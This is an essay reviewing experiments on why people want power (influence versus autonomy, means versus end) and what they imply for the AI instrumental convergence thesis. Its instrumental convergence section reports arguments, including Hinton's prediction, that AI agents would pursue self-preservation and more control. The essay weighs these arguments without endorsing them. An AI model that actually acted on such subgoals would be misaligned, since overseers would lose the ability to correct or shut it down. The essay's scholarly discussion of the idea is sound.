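# Do people want power for its own sake, or for freedom and their own goals? The experiments, and what they imply for instrumental convergence

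## What does it mean to want power, and why does the reason matter?

People who want power may want different things from it. An employee who applies to manage her team may look forward to directing her colleagues, handing out their tasks and judging their work. Or she may be tired of a supervisor who sets her hours and rewrites her reports, and see the manager's job as the nearest way out. She would file the same application either way, so her choices reveal her motive only when the firm offers something else, such as a specialist post with equal pay, no subordinates and nobody checking her work. She has every reason to accept that post if she wants to escape supervision, but hardly any if she wants to direct others.

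Psychologists have studied the desire for power for more than sixty years. It now also interests people who study AI, some of whom argue that agents with almost any goal would seek power because it would be useful to them. Humans are an obvious test case for this argument, but whether their behavior supports it depends on why they want power.

### Control over others and control over oneself

Social psychologists usually define power through resources. *Redefining power in social psychology* (Bettache, Travaglino and Beattie, 2025) describes the dominant definition as unequal control over things that people value, including money, food, status, support and information. Whoever controls more of these can affect what others do and has less need to do what others want. A manager has power over her team because she controls their raises and references, while the team controls little that she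 needs. *Does Influence Beget Autonomy?* (Leach, Weick and Lammers, 2017) uses a broader definition, the ability to determine rewards and punishments that matter to a person, but both definitions treat power as control over outcomes that somebody values.

The outcomes a person controls may be other people's or their own. Psychologists call control over what happens to other people influence, or social power. They call control over what happens to oneself, free from others' control, autonomy, or personal power. *A two-factor scale of perceived power* (Kim and May, 2025) measures the two separately with a ten-item questionnaire. The influence items include "People take orders from me", and the autonomy items include "I can ignore others when I make my decisions". Among 275 American students, the two scores had practically no correlation (0.01), although the figure varied from sample to sample.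 In another sample of 244 American adults, average agreement on a seven-point scale ranged from 4.4 to 5.4 for the autonomy items and from 2.7 to 3.4 for the influence items. Most people seem to feel that they have a fair degree of control over their own lives but little over other people's.

Managers tend to have more autonomy than the people they manage, but people can feel they have influence without autonomy, or autonomy without influence. Leach and colleagues showed this by pooling studies in which almost 800 people recalled an event from their own lives when they controlled others, had no control over others, were free of others' control, or were subject to it. Participants then rated how much influence and autonomy they had had. Events in which people controlled others felt no more autonomous than events in which they did not (a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, statistically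 indistinguishable from zero). They felt less autonomous than events in which nobody controlled the person (by 0.70), but more autonomous than events in which somebody did (by 1.41). Leach and colleagues conclude that gaining influence may restore autonomy to people who have lost it, though not as much as direct freedom from others would. Because participants chose their own memories, we can't infer from the comparison what a promotion would do for our employee.

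Researchers use the word "autonomy" in two senses. Kim and May use it to mean acting on one's own values. They give the example of a son who refuses his parents' demand that he become a doctor, then chooses a career in law that does not interest him either. They say he has personal power but little autonomy. Leach and colleagues use the word more loosely, for the ability to resist others' influence. The son has plenty of autonomy in this looser sense, which is the one that matters for the desire for power.

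Bettache and colleagues criticise the dominant definition of power, arguing that it rests largely on brief laboratory exercises with Western students and misses what power may mean to a group with few resources, such as the collective resilience of Black Americans under oppression. They also cite an experiment by Wildschut and Insko in which control over others' outcomes and control over one's own both made players more competitive, so the two kinds of power do not always differ in their effects. The distinction is still usable, but these criticisms are a reason for caution about applying results from one population to people in general.

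### Power as a means and power as an end

A second distinction is between instrumental and intrinsic motives for power. A person's motive is instrumental when she wants power for what it helps her get, and intrinsic when she wants it for itself, even when it brings nothing else. This distinction is independent of the first. A person can want influence as a means to something else or want autonomy for itself, as the employee's possible reasons for wanting the manager's job show.

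| | As a means (instrumental) | As an end (intrinsic) |
|---|---|---|
| **Influence** | She needs authority over the team to get a project finished that she cares about. | She enjoys having colleagues act on her word, whatever the work is. |
| **Autonomy** | She wants to set her own hours so that she can look after her father. | She cannot bear being told what to do, even when she would have done the same thing anyway. |

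Kim and May, drawing on earlier work on human motivation, treat a sense of autonomy as an innate psychological need. They note that people who lack it feel bad and try to regain control. On that view, people really do want autonomy as an end, as in the lower right-hand cell, though it may also be useful to them.

Motives can also form chains. The employee may want influence because it will free her from her supervisor, and want that freedom for its own sake. Or she may want the freedom for her father's sake, in which case neither kind of power is an end for her. If experiments showed that autonomy predicts the desire for power better than influence does, that would suggest that influence is often a means, but it would leave open whether autonomy is a means too.

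In principle, we can tell the motives apart by changing what power brings. Someone with an instrumental motive should lose interest when power stops helping, or when something easier to get does the same job, while someone with an intrinsic motive should still want power and even be prepared to give something up for it. Inesi, Botti and colleagues (2011) reasoned this way in *Power and Choice*, proposing that power and choice both feed a sense of personal control. If so, people who lack one should want more of the other, just as the specialist post might end our employee's wish to manage. In practice, it is hard to make sure that power brings nothing else, because directing people tends to come with status, gratitude and better pay.

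### The need for power and how psychologists measure it

Wanting influence as an end has its own research tradition. The psychologists David McClelland and David Winter studied what they called the need for power, a lasting disposition to enjoy having an impact on others. *Implicit motives* (Schultheiss and Köllner, 2021) follows Winter's 1973 definition, in which people high in this need enjoy having a physical, mental or emotional impact on others and find it unpleasant when others have an impact on them. The second half does not fit neatly into the table because disliking other people's impact is close to wanting autonomy, so a high score may reflect a desire for autonomy as well as for influence.

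Impact is also broader than domination. Under the scoring rules for the need for power, unsolicited help counts as a sign of it, and people with a strong need for power can be warm and generous when that helps them have an impact. In *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2022) showed half of 140 Chinese students a film clip of prison guards enjoying authority over prisoners, and the other half a nature documentary. They then gave each student ten yuan and invited them to donate to a girl in need. When an experimenter recorded the gift, students who had watched the guards gave 5.71 yuan on average and the others gave 3.60. When the gift was private, the averages were 2.91 and 3.14, with no reliable difference. Wang and colleagues interpret the public generosity as an attempt to gain a good reputation. If they are right, even a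 newly aroused desire for power can be partly a means to something else.

To check that the clip had worked, Wang and colleagues showed people pictures and had them tick statements about what the characters think and feel. Schultheiss (2021), in *Discrepancies Between Explicit Feelings of Power and Implicit Power Motives*, argues that tests of this type do not measure the need for power at all, and are closer to asking people to describe themselves. If he is right, the test may not show whether the clip worked.

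The standard instrument in McClelland's tradition is the Picture Story Exercise. Participants look at four to eight pictures of people in social situations, such as a captain talking to a passenger, and write a short imaginative story about each one, without being asked what they themselves want. Trained coders then count how often certain kinds of imagery appear in the stories. To choose which imagery to count, Winter compared stories people wrote after hearing charismatic speeches with stories written after neutral travel reports. The imagery that distinguished the first group went into the scoring manual. People who use a lot of this imagery without hearing a speech first score high on the need for power.

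Two coders usually agree well, with correlations above 0.75, but a person's score is less stable over time. Schultheiss and Köllner report that it correlates 0.71 with a second score a day later, 0.52 after a month and 0.37 after a year. They call this acceptable, but 0.37 is rather low for a disposition that is supposed to last.

More surprisingly, the stories and people's own accounts of themselves hardly agree. *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) pooled 56 samples with 6,151 people, covering the needs for achievement, affiliation and power. For power, the correlation between picture-story scores and self-reports was 0.04, not reliably different from zero. People may not like to admit that they enjoy power, but that can't fully explain the result, because the correlations for achievement and affiliation were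 only 0.14 and 0.12, and few people are ashamed of wanting to do well or to have friends. Köllner and Schultheiss favour McClelland's explanation that two separate systems steer behaviour and people have little insight into one of them.

Picture-story scores also tend to be better at predicting performance and nonverbal behaviour, and self-reports better at predicting choices and judgments, although Schultheiss and Köllner warn that this division is rough. An experiment that asks people whether they would like a powerful job, and why, therefore measures the motives they ascribe to themselves. Our employee might honestly say that she wants the promotion for her independence, and still get a lot of pleasure from giving orders once she has it.

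### Instrumental convergence

Researchers who worry about AI approach power by asking which means would be useful to an agent whatever its final goals (the things it wants for their own sake), rather than what it happens to enjoy. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis of instrumental convergence its best-known wording. He wrote that achieving certain things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a great variety of goals and circumstances, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In the stock example, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an agent that wants to fetch the coffee has a reason to stay alive, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

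*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates two claims in Bostrom's sentence. The first is that some things would help agents with many different goals. The second is that many agents will pursue those things. Bostrom infers the second from the first.

Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, reasoning better, having better technology, and acquiring resources, but not power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that later writers made power a convergent goal in its own right, and that many if not all of the usual candidates count as power, because each adds to an agent's ability to get what it wants. This idea of power is broader than the psychologists'. A hermit with a full granary and a good axe has this kind of power but no influence over anyone. Once other agents are around, influence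 and autonomy also matter, since others can help with a goal or get in its way.

Bostrom has a purely instrumental motive in mind, so he dislikes the word "drive", which the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had used in earlier papers on the same idea. Bostrom points out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, yet most people file one because failing to do so brings trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want. An agent could likewise seek power without liking it.

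Writers on both sides of the argument appeal to human beings because they are the best-studied agents that make long plans and compete over resources. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who told the World Economic Forum in January that four billion years of evolution show that anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate. The article's author suspects that this is a skewed picture of evolution. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun drew the opposite lesson from our ancestry. They argued that humans connect intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors to dominate and so to reproduce, and that the urge to dominate came from natural selection, which AI systems never went through.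 They added that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies.

Others make arguments that don't depend on an inherited urge. Fortune (2025) reported a talk in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described instrumental convergence in everyday language, predicting that smart AI agents would quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. Thorstad, a sceptic, argues that ordinary people find money useful for all sorts of goals but would still not rob a bank to get it.

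Why people seek power determines which of these appeals has any force. If people mostly want power because it serves whatever else they want, they are instances of the pattern Bostrom describes, and their behaviour is at least some evidence about other agents with goals. If they mostly enjoy power for itself, because natural selection left them with a taste for it, their ambition is much weaker evidence about an agent with a different origin, which is roughly Zador and LeCun's point. The same would apply if people want autonomy as an end, since that would also be an inherited need that a machine may or may not share.

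But even an inherited taste for power might not be neutral between the two sides. If our ancestors evolved a liking for power, it was presumably because power helped them to eat, mate and protect their young. Someone who enjoys power need not be thinking of any of those things, but the usefulness of power would still explain why they enjoy it. Natural selection would have played the role that Bostrom assigns to the agent's own reasoning.

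## Do people want power to control others or to be free from them?

Joris Lammers, Janka Stoker, Floor Rink and Adam Galinsky tested these two motives against each other in nine studies in Europe, the United States and India, published together in 2016. They started from the idea that people can experience having power mainly as influence or mainly as autonomy, and lacking power mainly as a lack of one or the other. They asked which of these experiences goes with wanting power.

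Lammers and colleagues found that experiencing power as autonomy predicted the desire for it, while experiencing it as influence did not. Gaining autonomy also satisfied that desire, but gaining influence did not. Both results make sense if people want power for the autonomy it gives them, since they would then have less reason to seek power once they had autonomy from another source. They concluded that people want power to control their own lives and are much less interested in controlling others.

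### How the studies separated autonomy from influence

Power usually makes people feel both influential and autonomous, which makes the two feelings hard to separate. Leach and colleagues, a team that includes Lammers, note that typical powerful states made people in the 2016 studies feel more of both, and typical powerless states made them feel less of both. Lammers and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. The first, measured mediation, is to compare people in strong and weak positions, ask how influential and how autonomous they feel, and work out which feeling accounts for the difference in their desire for power. But people who feel free may also be more confident than others, or older, which could affect how much power they want. The second is to change the feeling itself by randomly assigning people to a task that makes them feel more or less free, or more or less influential, so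 that confident people end up in every group about equally often.

Two of the nine studies, 4a and 4b, manipulated the feelings through memory. Lammers and colleagues recruited 205 people in the United States and 181 in India through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked each of them to recall one of four kinds of experience. Participants also rated how much influence and autonomy they had had at the time, on seven-point scales. Leach and colleagues later published the average ratings:

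| Participants recalled a time when they were... | Influence (US) | Autonomy (US) | Influence (India) | Autonomy (India) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trying to influence or control others | 4.9 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| not trying to influence or control others | 2.7 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| free to control their own fate | 3.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| not free to control their own fate | 2.2 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 |

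The memory task separated the two kinds of power fairly well among Americans, but it changed autonomy more than influence. Recalling freedom rather than a lack of it raised Americans' autonomy ratings by 4.0 points, while recalling attempts at influence rather than a lack of them raised influence ratings by only 2.2. In India the differences were 1.7 and 0.4, and the memories of freedom and unfreedom differed more in influence (by 0.7) than the memories meant to differ in influence. If influence seems to matter less than autonomy for the desire for power, that may be partly because the researchers changed it less.

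The wording of the instructions probably contributed. The autonomy groups recalled being free or not being free, while the influence groups recalled "trying to influence or control other people" or not trying. Someone asked to recall trying could describe a time she urged her colleagues to adopt a plan and failed to persuade them, which would fit the instruction but involve hardly any power.

Uneven instructions can't explain the whole pattern, because these were only two of the nine studies, and some of the others were correlational and did not assign people to experiences. But the uneven instructions are a reason to trust the positive finding about autonomy more than the negative finding about influence.

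Marius van Dijke and Matthijs Poppe had reached a similar conclusion in 2006. According to Leach and colleagues' summary, people who could increase either kind of power were more likely to increase their autonomy than their influence, as in the 2016 studies. Van Dijke and Poppe argued that people try to gain power over others because they want to depend on them less.

People's preference between two gains is easier to interpret than their explanation of why they want power, because they may not know their own reasons. Our employee faces the same kind of choice when the firm offers her the specialist post. But the preference shows only which gain people want more. Someone who takes the specialist post might also have enjoyed managing, and she might have chosen differently between a small gain in independence and a large gain in authority. Independence and authority have no common unit, so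 we can't make the two offers equal.

People don't seem to choose autonomy simply because they are short of it. Kim and May's American respondents felt, on average, that they already had a good deal more autonomy than influence. If people just wanted whatever they had least of, most of them would ask for influence.

However, people don't always prefer autonomy. Ecker, Imhoff and Lammers found in a 2021 paper, listed on the University of Cologne's *Chair Lammers Group* page, that failures of self-control made people more inclined to submit to others to avoid further failures. A smoker does something similar when she hands her cigarettes to her husband and tells him not to give them back. If people give up autonomy when it gets in the way of their goals, they value it at least partly as a means, even if they also value it for itself.

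### Can people get enough power?

The finding that gaining autonomy quenches the desire for power is a claim about satiation, meaning that a desire fades once someone has enough of what they wanted. Inesi and colleagues had already looked for satiation in 2011, when they studied power and choice as two sources of personal control. They predicted that people who lack one source would want more of the other. They also predicted a threshold, so that people who already have one source would gain little from the second.

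The Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control*, a press summary of the work, describes experiments on whether power and choice can substitute for each other. In one task, people played a boss or an employee and then considered a shop with three options and a shop with fifteen. Those who lacked power were keener on the larger selection. Conversely, people who lacked choice wanted power more. Either power or choice could be enough, as the threshold predicts. In 2021, Lammers and Imhoff reported another substitute. In simulated dating situations, people who chronically felt short of personal control said they preferred partners with high-status characteristics.

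In the experiments of Inesi and colleagues, power and choice are substitutes, so power can satisfy a desire for choice. In the 2016 studies, gaining influence did not satisfy the desire for power. These findings would conflict if "power" meant the same thing in both, but someone who imagines being a boss imagines both giving orders and having fewer to follow. Having fewer orders to follow could be what satisfies her, rather than influence over others. The 2016 studies tried to separate the two, and their results suggest that autonomy is what satisfies the desire for power.

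Gaining influence may fail to quench the desire for power because people don't particularly want influence, so getting some makes no difference to them. But they may also want it so much that a little more doesn't satisfy them, just as a keen stamp collector who buys a stamp goes on wanting stamps. We can't tell from the quenching result alone which explanation is right. Distinguishing them depends on the other main result, that experiencing power as influence does not predict wanting it, and this is a null result of the kind that uneven instructions can produce.

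It is also unclear whether autonomy reduces the desire for power or a lack of autonomy increases it. Studies 4a and 4b had no neutral group, such as people recalling a shopping trip, so any difference between people who recalled freedom and people who recalled constraint could come from either group. If it comes entirely from the constrained group, because constraint makes people want more power than they usually do, then giving them freedom would only return them to their usual level of desire. We would not know what, if anything, would reduce it further. The specialist post would work for the employee's firm either way, but the distinction matters a great deal for the idea that people who are already free have as much power as they want.

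There is less evidence from people who hold power in real life. Lammers and colleagues at the University of Groningen sent a questionnaire to highly educated readers of the Dutch magazine Intermediair, and about a thousand replied. Univers' *Power is not addictive*, an article in Tilburg University's newspaper, reports that people in senior positions did not want power more than people without a management position. That counts against the popular belief that having power makes people want more of it. It also doesn't fit a simple satiation account, which predicts that senior people would want less. But people who want power are presumably more likely to seek senior jobs, so senior people may have wanted it more than others at the start and lost some of that desire since. A survey at a single point in time can't test this. Researchers would have to question the same people before and after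 a promotion.

In 2024, Liu, Luan, Li, Stoker and Lammers reported that feeling powerful increases people's desire for social distance from others but reduces their sense of having it. Keeping others at a distance is one way to be independent of them, though social distance is not the same as autonomy. If the result extends to autonomy, feeling powerful may increase people's desire for independence rather than satisfy it, while making them feel less independent.

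### Does influence make people free?

If people want influence because it will free them from others, those who have influence should feel free. Leach and colleagues expected this and were surprised that felt freedom differed by only 0.15 standard deviations between episodes with and without control over others. One of the three researchers, Lammers, had treated influence as a route to autonomy in a 2016 paper.

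The average combines three samples whose published means imply quite different effects. Among the Americans in Study 4a, people who recalled trying to control others felt 0.40 standard deviations less autonomous than people who recalled not trying. Among the Indians in Study 4b, they felt 0.18 standard deviations more autonomous, and in Leach and colleagues' own sample of European students, 0.65 more. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from -0.47 to 0.77, which is compatible with influence either reducing people's autonomy by a fair amount or increasing it a lot.

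The studies differed in their instructions as well as their countries. Leach and colleagues asked students to recall a time when somebody depended on them and they had complete control over what happened to that person, rather than a time when they tried to influence people. These students rated their autonomy at 6.7 on a nine-point scale, almost the same as students who recalled being completely independent (6.8). Having influence may therefore feel freer than trying to get it. But the samples also differed in age and how they were recruited, so the wording is only one possible explanation.

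But even the students' result depends partly on the comparison group. Students who recalled having no control over anyone rated their autonomy at 5.1, lower than those who recalled a trip to the supermarket (6.2). Students who recalled controlling others reported more autonomy than the no-control group, but only about 0.2 standard deviations more than the supermarket group, which is too little to distinguish from zero in groups of under sixty.

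The difference between controlling others and being controlled is much larger, at 1.41, and more consistent, with the same direction in all three samples. This comparison best fits our employee, who has a lot of autonomy to regain. A colleague who already works as she pleases would gain little freedom from the manager's job, so she would need another reason to want it.

A second study by Leach and colleagues supports this reading. They asked 266 students, most of them women, how much influence they generally had over others and how much control they had over their own lives. The two were weakly correlated overall (0.21). When they estimated the relationship separately at different levels of power, it was generally stronger at low levels and weaker at high ones. This resembles the threshold that Inesi and colleagues proposed, although a survey can't show which kind of power leads to the other.

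Leach and colleagues suggest that influence brings so little freedom to people who already have enough of it because modern leaders have to look after their subordinates' interests and face regular appraisals, sometimes by the subordinates themselves. Each step up brings more discretion but also more responsibility and scrutiny. The researchers suggest that people overlook this when they imagine having power because tyrants and overpaid bankers come to mind more readily than conscientious managers.

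If that is right, the 2016 and 2017 findings don't contradict each other, because the first concern what makes people want power and the second concern what it is like to have it. People can want influence because they believe it will give them autonomy, even if it is a poor way to get it. The employee may take the manager's job to escape supervision, then find that she has to give her own manager a weekly report on the whole team.

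Leach and colleagues add that the last of the 2016 studies gives some indication that rank does bring autonomy at the very top of an organisation, where nobody evaluates or controls the person. If so, someone who only wants to be free of bosses would have a reason to keep seeking promotion until she reaches the top.

### The 2009 study and the Stapel affair

The claim that influence and autonomy are psychologically different rests partly on an earlier paper, *Differentiating Social and Personal Power* (Lammers, Stoker and Stapel, 2009). Stapel was later found to have fabricated data in many of his studies. In this paper's experiments, participants recalled having power over others, being independent of others' influence, or going to the shops. The paper reported that the two kinds of power had opposite effects on stereotyping but similar effects on behavioural approach, a readiness to act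 and pursue rewards. It also included a large field study.

The third author, Diederik Stapel, was a Dutch social psychologist who invented data. Three investigating committees established fraud in 55 of his publications, according to the University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012). The earliest case they could confirm dates from 2004, according to Univers' *Levelt* (2012), so the 2009 paper falls in the period of his fraud.

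Whether to trust a paper with Stapel's name on it depends largely on who collected the data. *Massive Fraud Uncovered in Work by Social Psychologist* (Callaway, 2011) describes Stapel's usual method. He would design an experiment with a colleague or student, offer to gather the data through his contacts elsewhere, and return weeks later with a file he had made up. Lammers, who wrote his doctorate under Stapel, told Callaway that he had worked independently and collected all his doctoral data himself. The investigators said in their interim report that Lammers's dissertation was not under suspicion, and they found in their final report that no co-authors or doctoral students were directly involved in the fraud.

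In October 2011, Lammers had also written on his university web page that he had collected all the data in the papers listed there, or personally supervised their collection, and that he had left out one article he was unsure about. Univers' *All research done by Stapel under scrutiny* (2011) compared the page with Stapel's publications and found one joint paper missing, a different one by the same three authors on power, behavioural approach and income. Lammers was therefore presumably vouching for the 2009 paper. He soon removed the note, and his current publication list includes both papers. This evidence makes it more likely than not that the 2009 data are genuine, though it is not an official clearance.

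Mayiwar and Lai (2019), in *Replication of Study 1 in “Differentiating Social and Personal Power”*, repeated the experiment with 295 participants instead of the original 113. They did not find the original effects on behavioural approach. As in the original, people who recalled power over others stereotyped less than people who recalled independence, but the effects were considerably smaller and neither group differed reliably from the control group. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Differentiating Social and Personal Power*.

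*Social and Personal Power*, the original team's invited reply, disputes that verdict. It argues that the new results largely support the original ones, because the two kinds of power again differed in their effect on stereotyping and again did not differ in their effect on approach. It attributes the weaker effect on stereotyping to an unreliable measure, and the missing effect on approach to a change in the instructions. Those are fair points about a single replication. But an experiment in which neither kind of power had a detectable effect on approach gives little support to the claim that their effects on it are similar.

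Neither the original experiment nor the replication measured how much power people wanted, so their results bear on the 2016 conclusion only indirectly. They suggest that people respond differently to memories of influence and memories of autonomy, but that the differences are probably smaller than first reported. The 2016 studies do not depend on Stapel, who was not an author, and the University of Cologne lists their data as publicly available.

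Leach and colleagues included the 2009 data in some of their averages. These data did not affect the figures of 0.15 and 1.41, because the 2009 experiment had no groups that recalled a lack of power. Leaving them out reduces the gap in autonomy between controlling others and being independent only from 0.70 to about 0.6 standard deviations, with controlling others still feeling less autonomous.

### Memories and self-reports

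Studies 4a and 4b share a method and some problems with the 2009 experiment. *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power* (Rinderknecht, 2019) reports that many Mechanical Turk workers dislike writing about past experiences of power. Someone who resents the task may write very little, or write the first thing that comes to mind, and then the memory may not change how she feels. Requiring people to write an essay may also work against making them feel free.

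In a 2017 paper with Galinsky and two other colleagues, Lammers argued that the effect of recalling power depends on how easily the memory comes to mind. If most people have much less influence than autonomy, as in Kim and May's samples, they may find it harder to recall a time when they controlled somebody. Recalling influence could then have less effect than recalling autonomy for a reason unrelated to what people want.

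Participants may also guess what the researchers are looking for. Someone who has just described a time when she was not free can see a connection when she is then asked about wanting power. She may report a stronger desire for it because that seems the natural answer. The link between influence and wanting *more* power is less obvious, so such guesses would tend to favour the autonomy explanation.

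The findings also depend on what people understand by power. In everyday speech, a woman who leaves her job to work for herself may say that she has taken power over her own life. If people read a question about wanting power that way, we should expect their answers to depend on how free they feel, and we would learn little from that finding about why anyone wants to control others. Questions about particular positions are better, provided the description makes clear who gives orders to whom.

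Most people would more readily admit to wanting freedom than to wanting control over others, and Leach and colleagues note that many people disapprove of harsh uses of power. This is a serious problem for studies that ask people directly why they want power. It is less serious for experiments, because people who are reluctant to admit to ambition should turn up in every group. Reluctance could still distort the comparison if writing about controlling others made people ashamed of it, and so less willing to say that they wanted power. Shame alone would make influence appear to reduce the desire for power, and Lammers and colleagues found no such effect. But if remembering influence also made people want more of it, the two effects might have cancelled out and hidden the increase.

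All of these studies also rely on what people can report about themselves. Picture-story scores of the need for power barely correlate with self-reports, so a person might say she cares only about independence but often write stories about characters who make an impression on others. An experimenter could give such people more autonomy and see whether the power imagery in their stories declined. If it did, the case for satiation would no longer depend on how well people know themselves or how honest they are.

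Another drawback of ratings is that participants don't have to give anything up. A participant can say she doesn't want to control anyone without ever finding out whether she would turn down the chance. If she paid to decide what happens to a stranger, and gained no freedom by doing so, it would be hard to attribute her choice to a need for autonomy.

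## What do people choose when power costs them money?

Economists have run experiments in which participants receive money and can give up part of it for the right to decide something. At the end of the session, the experimenter draws one of their many choices at random and pays them accordingly, so someone who buys control over a stranger may go home with less money. Because people can put a price on both independence and authority, researchers can also compare how much they value each.

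Experimenters can remove the pay, status and independence that usually come with power. They can fix what a participant earns, keep her identity secret and check separately whether she cares about the result of her decision. If she still pays to make the decision, she seems to value deciding for its own sake.

### Paying to decide for oneself

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) estimated how much people will give up to keep the right to make a decision. In the experiment's game, one participant, the principal, starts with the right to run a project that pays both her and another participant, the agent. She can run the project herself or let the agent run it. Whoever runs it chooses between two versions, one better for the principal and one better for the agent, and decides how much effort to put in. Effort costs money but makes success more likely.

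A principal may keep control of a project only because she expects the agent to put in little effort. To account for this, Bartling and colleagues asked each principal for the lowest effort at which she would let the agent run the project. If he had committed to at least that much, he took over. Otherwise, she stayed in charge. At exactly that minimum, she should find the two arrangements equally good. Each gives her a gamble whose odds and prizes depend on what the person in charge has chosen. Later in the session, the researchers showed her the same two gambles without mentioning a project or an agent, and found out what guaranteed sum she considered as good as each.

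Suppose she values the gamble from keeping the project at 100 points and the gamble from giving it up at 117. She found the two arrangements equally good, so being in charge must have been worth 17 points to her. On average, participants valued the gambles from giving up the project 16.7% more than the gambles from keeping it. Most of them placed some value on being in charge, and they gave up more to stay in charge when the stakes were higher. The result held across ten versions of the game.

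The same person priced both gambles knowing the odds, so neither pessimism about the agent nor dislike of risk can explain the gap. The estimate assumes that she carefully chose the minimum effort she asked for. If the question confused her and she set the minimum too high as a precaution, she would seem to value control more than she does.

*Preferences for Power* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2020) discusses two related results. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) found that principals kept decisions for themselves too often, even when delegating would have earned both players more, perhaps partly because they feared regretting it. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) found that people would rather bet on their own quiz performance than on a partner's. Some of them may have overrated their chances, but the bets are useful evidence because they gave nobody authority over anyone else.

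In Bartling and colleagues' experiment, a principal who keeps her project also keeps some control over the agent's earnings. They acknowledge that they can't tell from this design whether people want to affect someone else's pay or dislike having someone else affect theirs. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, tried to separate the motives in experiments in France and Japan. Participants in both countries valued control, but to the researchers' surprise, only self-reliance made a reliable difference, not a desire for independence from others or for power. Self-reliance is closer to autonomy than to influence, though the result suggests that people care more about doing things themselves than about preventing others from interfering.

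People pay more for autonomy than it earns them, so they seem to value it partly as an end in itself. For example, an employee might take a pay cut to set her own hours, even if she chose the same hours her supervisor would have set. Human ambition is therefore harder to use as evidence for instrumental convergence, which treats power as a means.

### Paying to decide for somebody else

Pikulina and Tergiman designed a game in which a player can buy power over another's earnings without gaining any autonomy. Two anonymous players each receive $12.30. One can pay a fee of up to $2, which varies by round, to set the other's earnings anywhere from $0 to $16.30. Paying doesn't free her from anybody's control, because she knows her own earnings either way and her partner has no decisions to make.

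She might still pay because she wants her partner to have more money, or less. To test this, the researchers later offered her a choice between the outcome she had bought and $12.30 for each player. For example, if she had paid $1 and left her partner with nothing, she now chose between $11.30 for herself with nothing for her partner, and $12.30 each. She should choose the first option again if she wanted that outcome, but if she only wanted to do the choosing, she has no reason to give up the dollar, because both options are now fixed.

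Of 288 students at Pennsylvania State University, 64% paid at least once to choose an outcome. In 55% of the cases where they paid, they later turned down the outcome they had bought. Pikulina and Tergiman classified the 178 students whose choices showed a clear limit to what they would pay. About 28% paid to choose but would not pay for the same outcomes afterwards, so they seem to have wanted control alone. This group would pay up to $1.08 on average, or 9% of what they started with. Another 48% paid neither to choose nor for the outcomes, and 19% cared about their partners' earnings.

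The amounts people gave their partners fit this classification. Those who cared about the outcome nearly always gave the maximum of $16.30. Those who wanted control gave anything from nothing to the maximum, averaging $9.91, and two-thirds of them gave a different amount when they played again. They seem to have had no firm view of what their partners should get.

Pikulina and Tergiman ran the game again with changes, and the results suggest that these students valued deciding what another person gets. The share who paid for control alone fell from 28% in the original game to 4% when a charity took the partner's place, and to 2% when paying only meant that a computer would set the partner's earnings at random. Each of these groups had only about fifty classifiable students, so 4% was two people and 2% was one, but the drop is too large to attribute to chance. When students could lower a partner's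 earnings but not raise them above $12.30, 21% still paid for control, though they would pay only 60 cents.

People don't always regard having more options as having more power. The researchers asked another 102 people to read short descriptions of everyday situations. They rated a chief executive's power over rewards at 4.0 out of 5 if he set each employee's reward separately, and at 2.7 if he gave everyone the same. But they thought a professor who gave marks out of 100 had no more power over grades than one who only passed or failed students.

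### Buying more power than one uses

In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) recruited 193 undergraduates at the University of Arizona and let people decide how much control to buy over a partner's earnings. Both players started with $12.30, and one of them, the chooser, could spend up to $2 to widen the range from which to pick the partner's earnings. How much each dollar widened the range changed from round to round.

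In a round where a dollar buys $2 in either direction, a chooser who spends $1 keeps $11.30 and can set her partner's earnings anywhere from $10.30 to $14.30. She needs to spend the whole dollar to pick $14.30. If she picks $13.30 instead, she has wasted 50 cents, because she could have spent only 50 cents, picked the same amount and kept $11.80. In some of the eleven rounds, a dollar bought as little as 25 cents in each direction or as much as $4, and in others the chooser could only raise or only lower her partner's earnings.

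Participants often wasted money in this way. On average, they didn't use 24% of the range they had paid for. Some of the waste came from rounds that allowed changes in only one direction, where a person might misread the screen, buy the power to lower her partner's earnings and then not want to use it. But even in rounds that allowed both directions, they left 13% unused, although the screen showed them the highest and lowest amounts they could choose. They also wasted no less in later rounds, so the waste doesn't seem to have come from still learning the rules. Gidseg concludes that people value having options over others even when they don't take them. But some people may just have spent a convenient sum without working out how much they needed.

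Gidseg also sorted the participants into four types by what they did with their power:

| Type | Share of participants | Behaviour over eleven rounds | Average spending per round | Average change to partner's earnings when they bought power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capricious | 37% | Raised partner's earnings at least once and lowered them at least once | $0.93 | +$0.53 |
| Benevolent | 28% | Raised them, never lowered them | $0.56 | +$1.94 |
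| Selfish | 24% | Bought power once or never | $0.03 | +$2.65 |
| Malevolent | 10% | Lowered them, never raised them | $0.85 | −$1.67 |

The labels describe behaviour, not motives. The clearest evidence for an intrinsic motive comes from the capricious participants, who paid to raise a partner's earnings in one round and to lower them in another. Every round began with the same equal amounts, so a fixed preference about the partner's earnings can't explain their choices. Benevolent participants may not have been motivated only by kindness, because when Gidseg later offered them a choice between the outcomes they had bought and $12.30 each, they took the equal split about three-quarters of the time. Malevolent participants took it almost every time.

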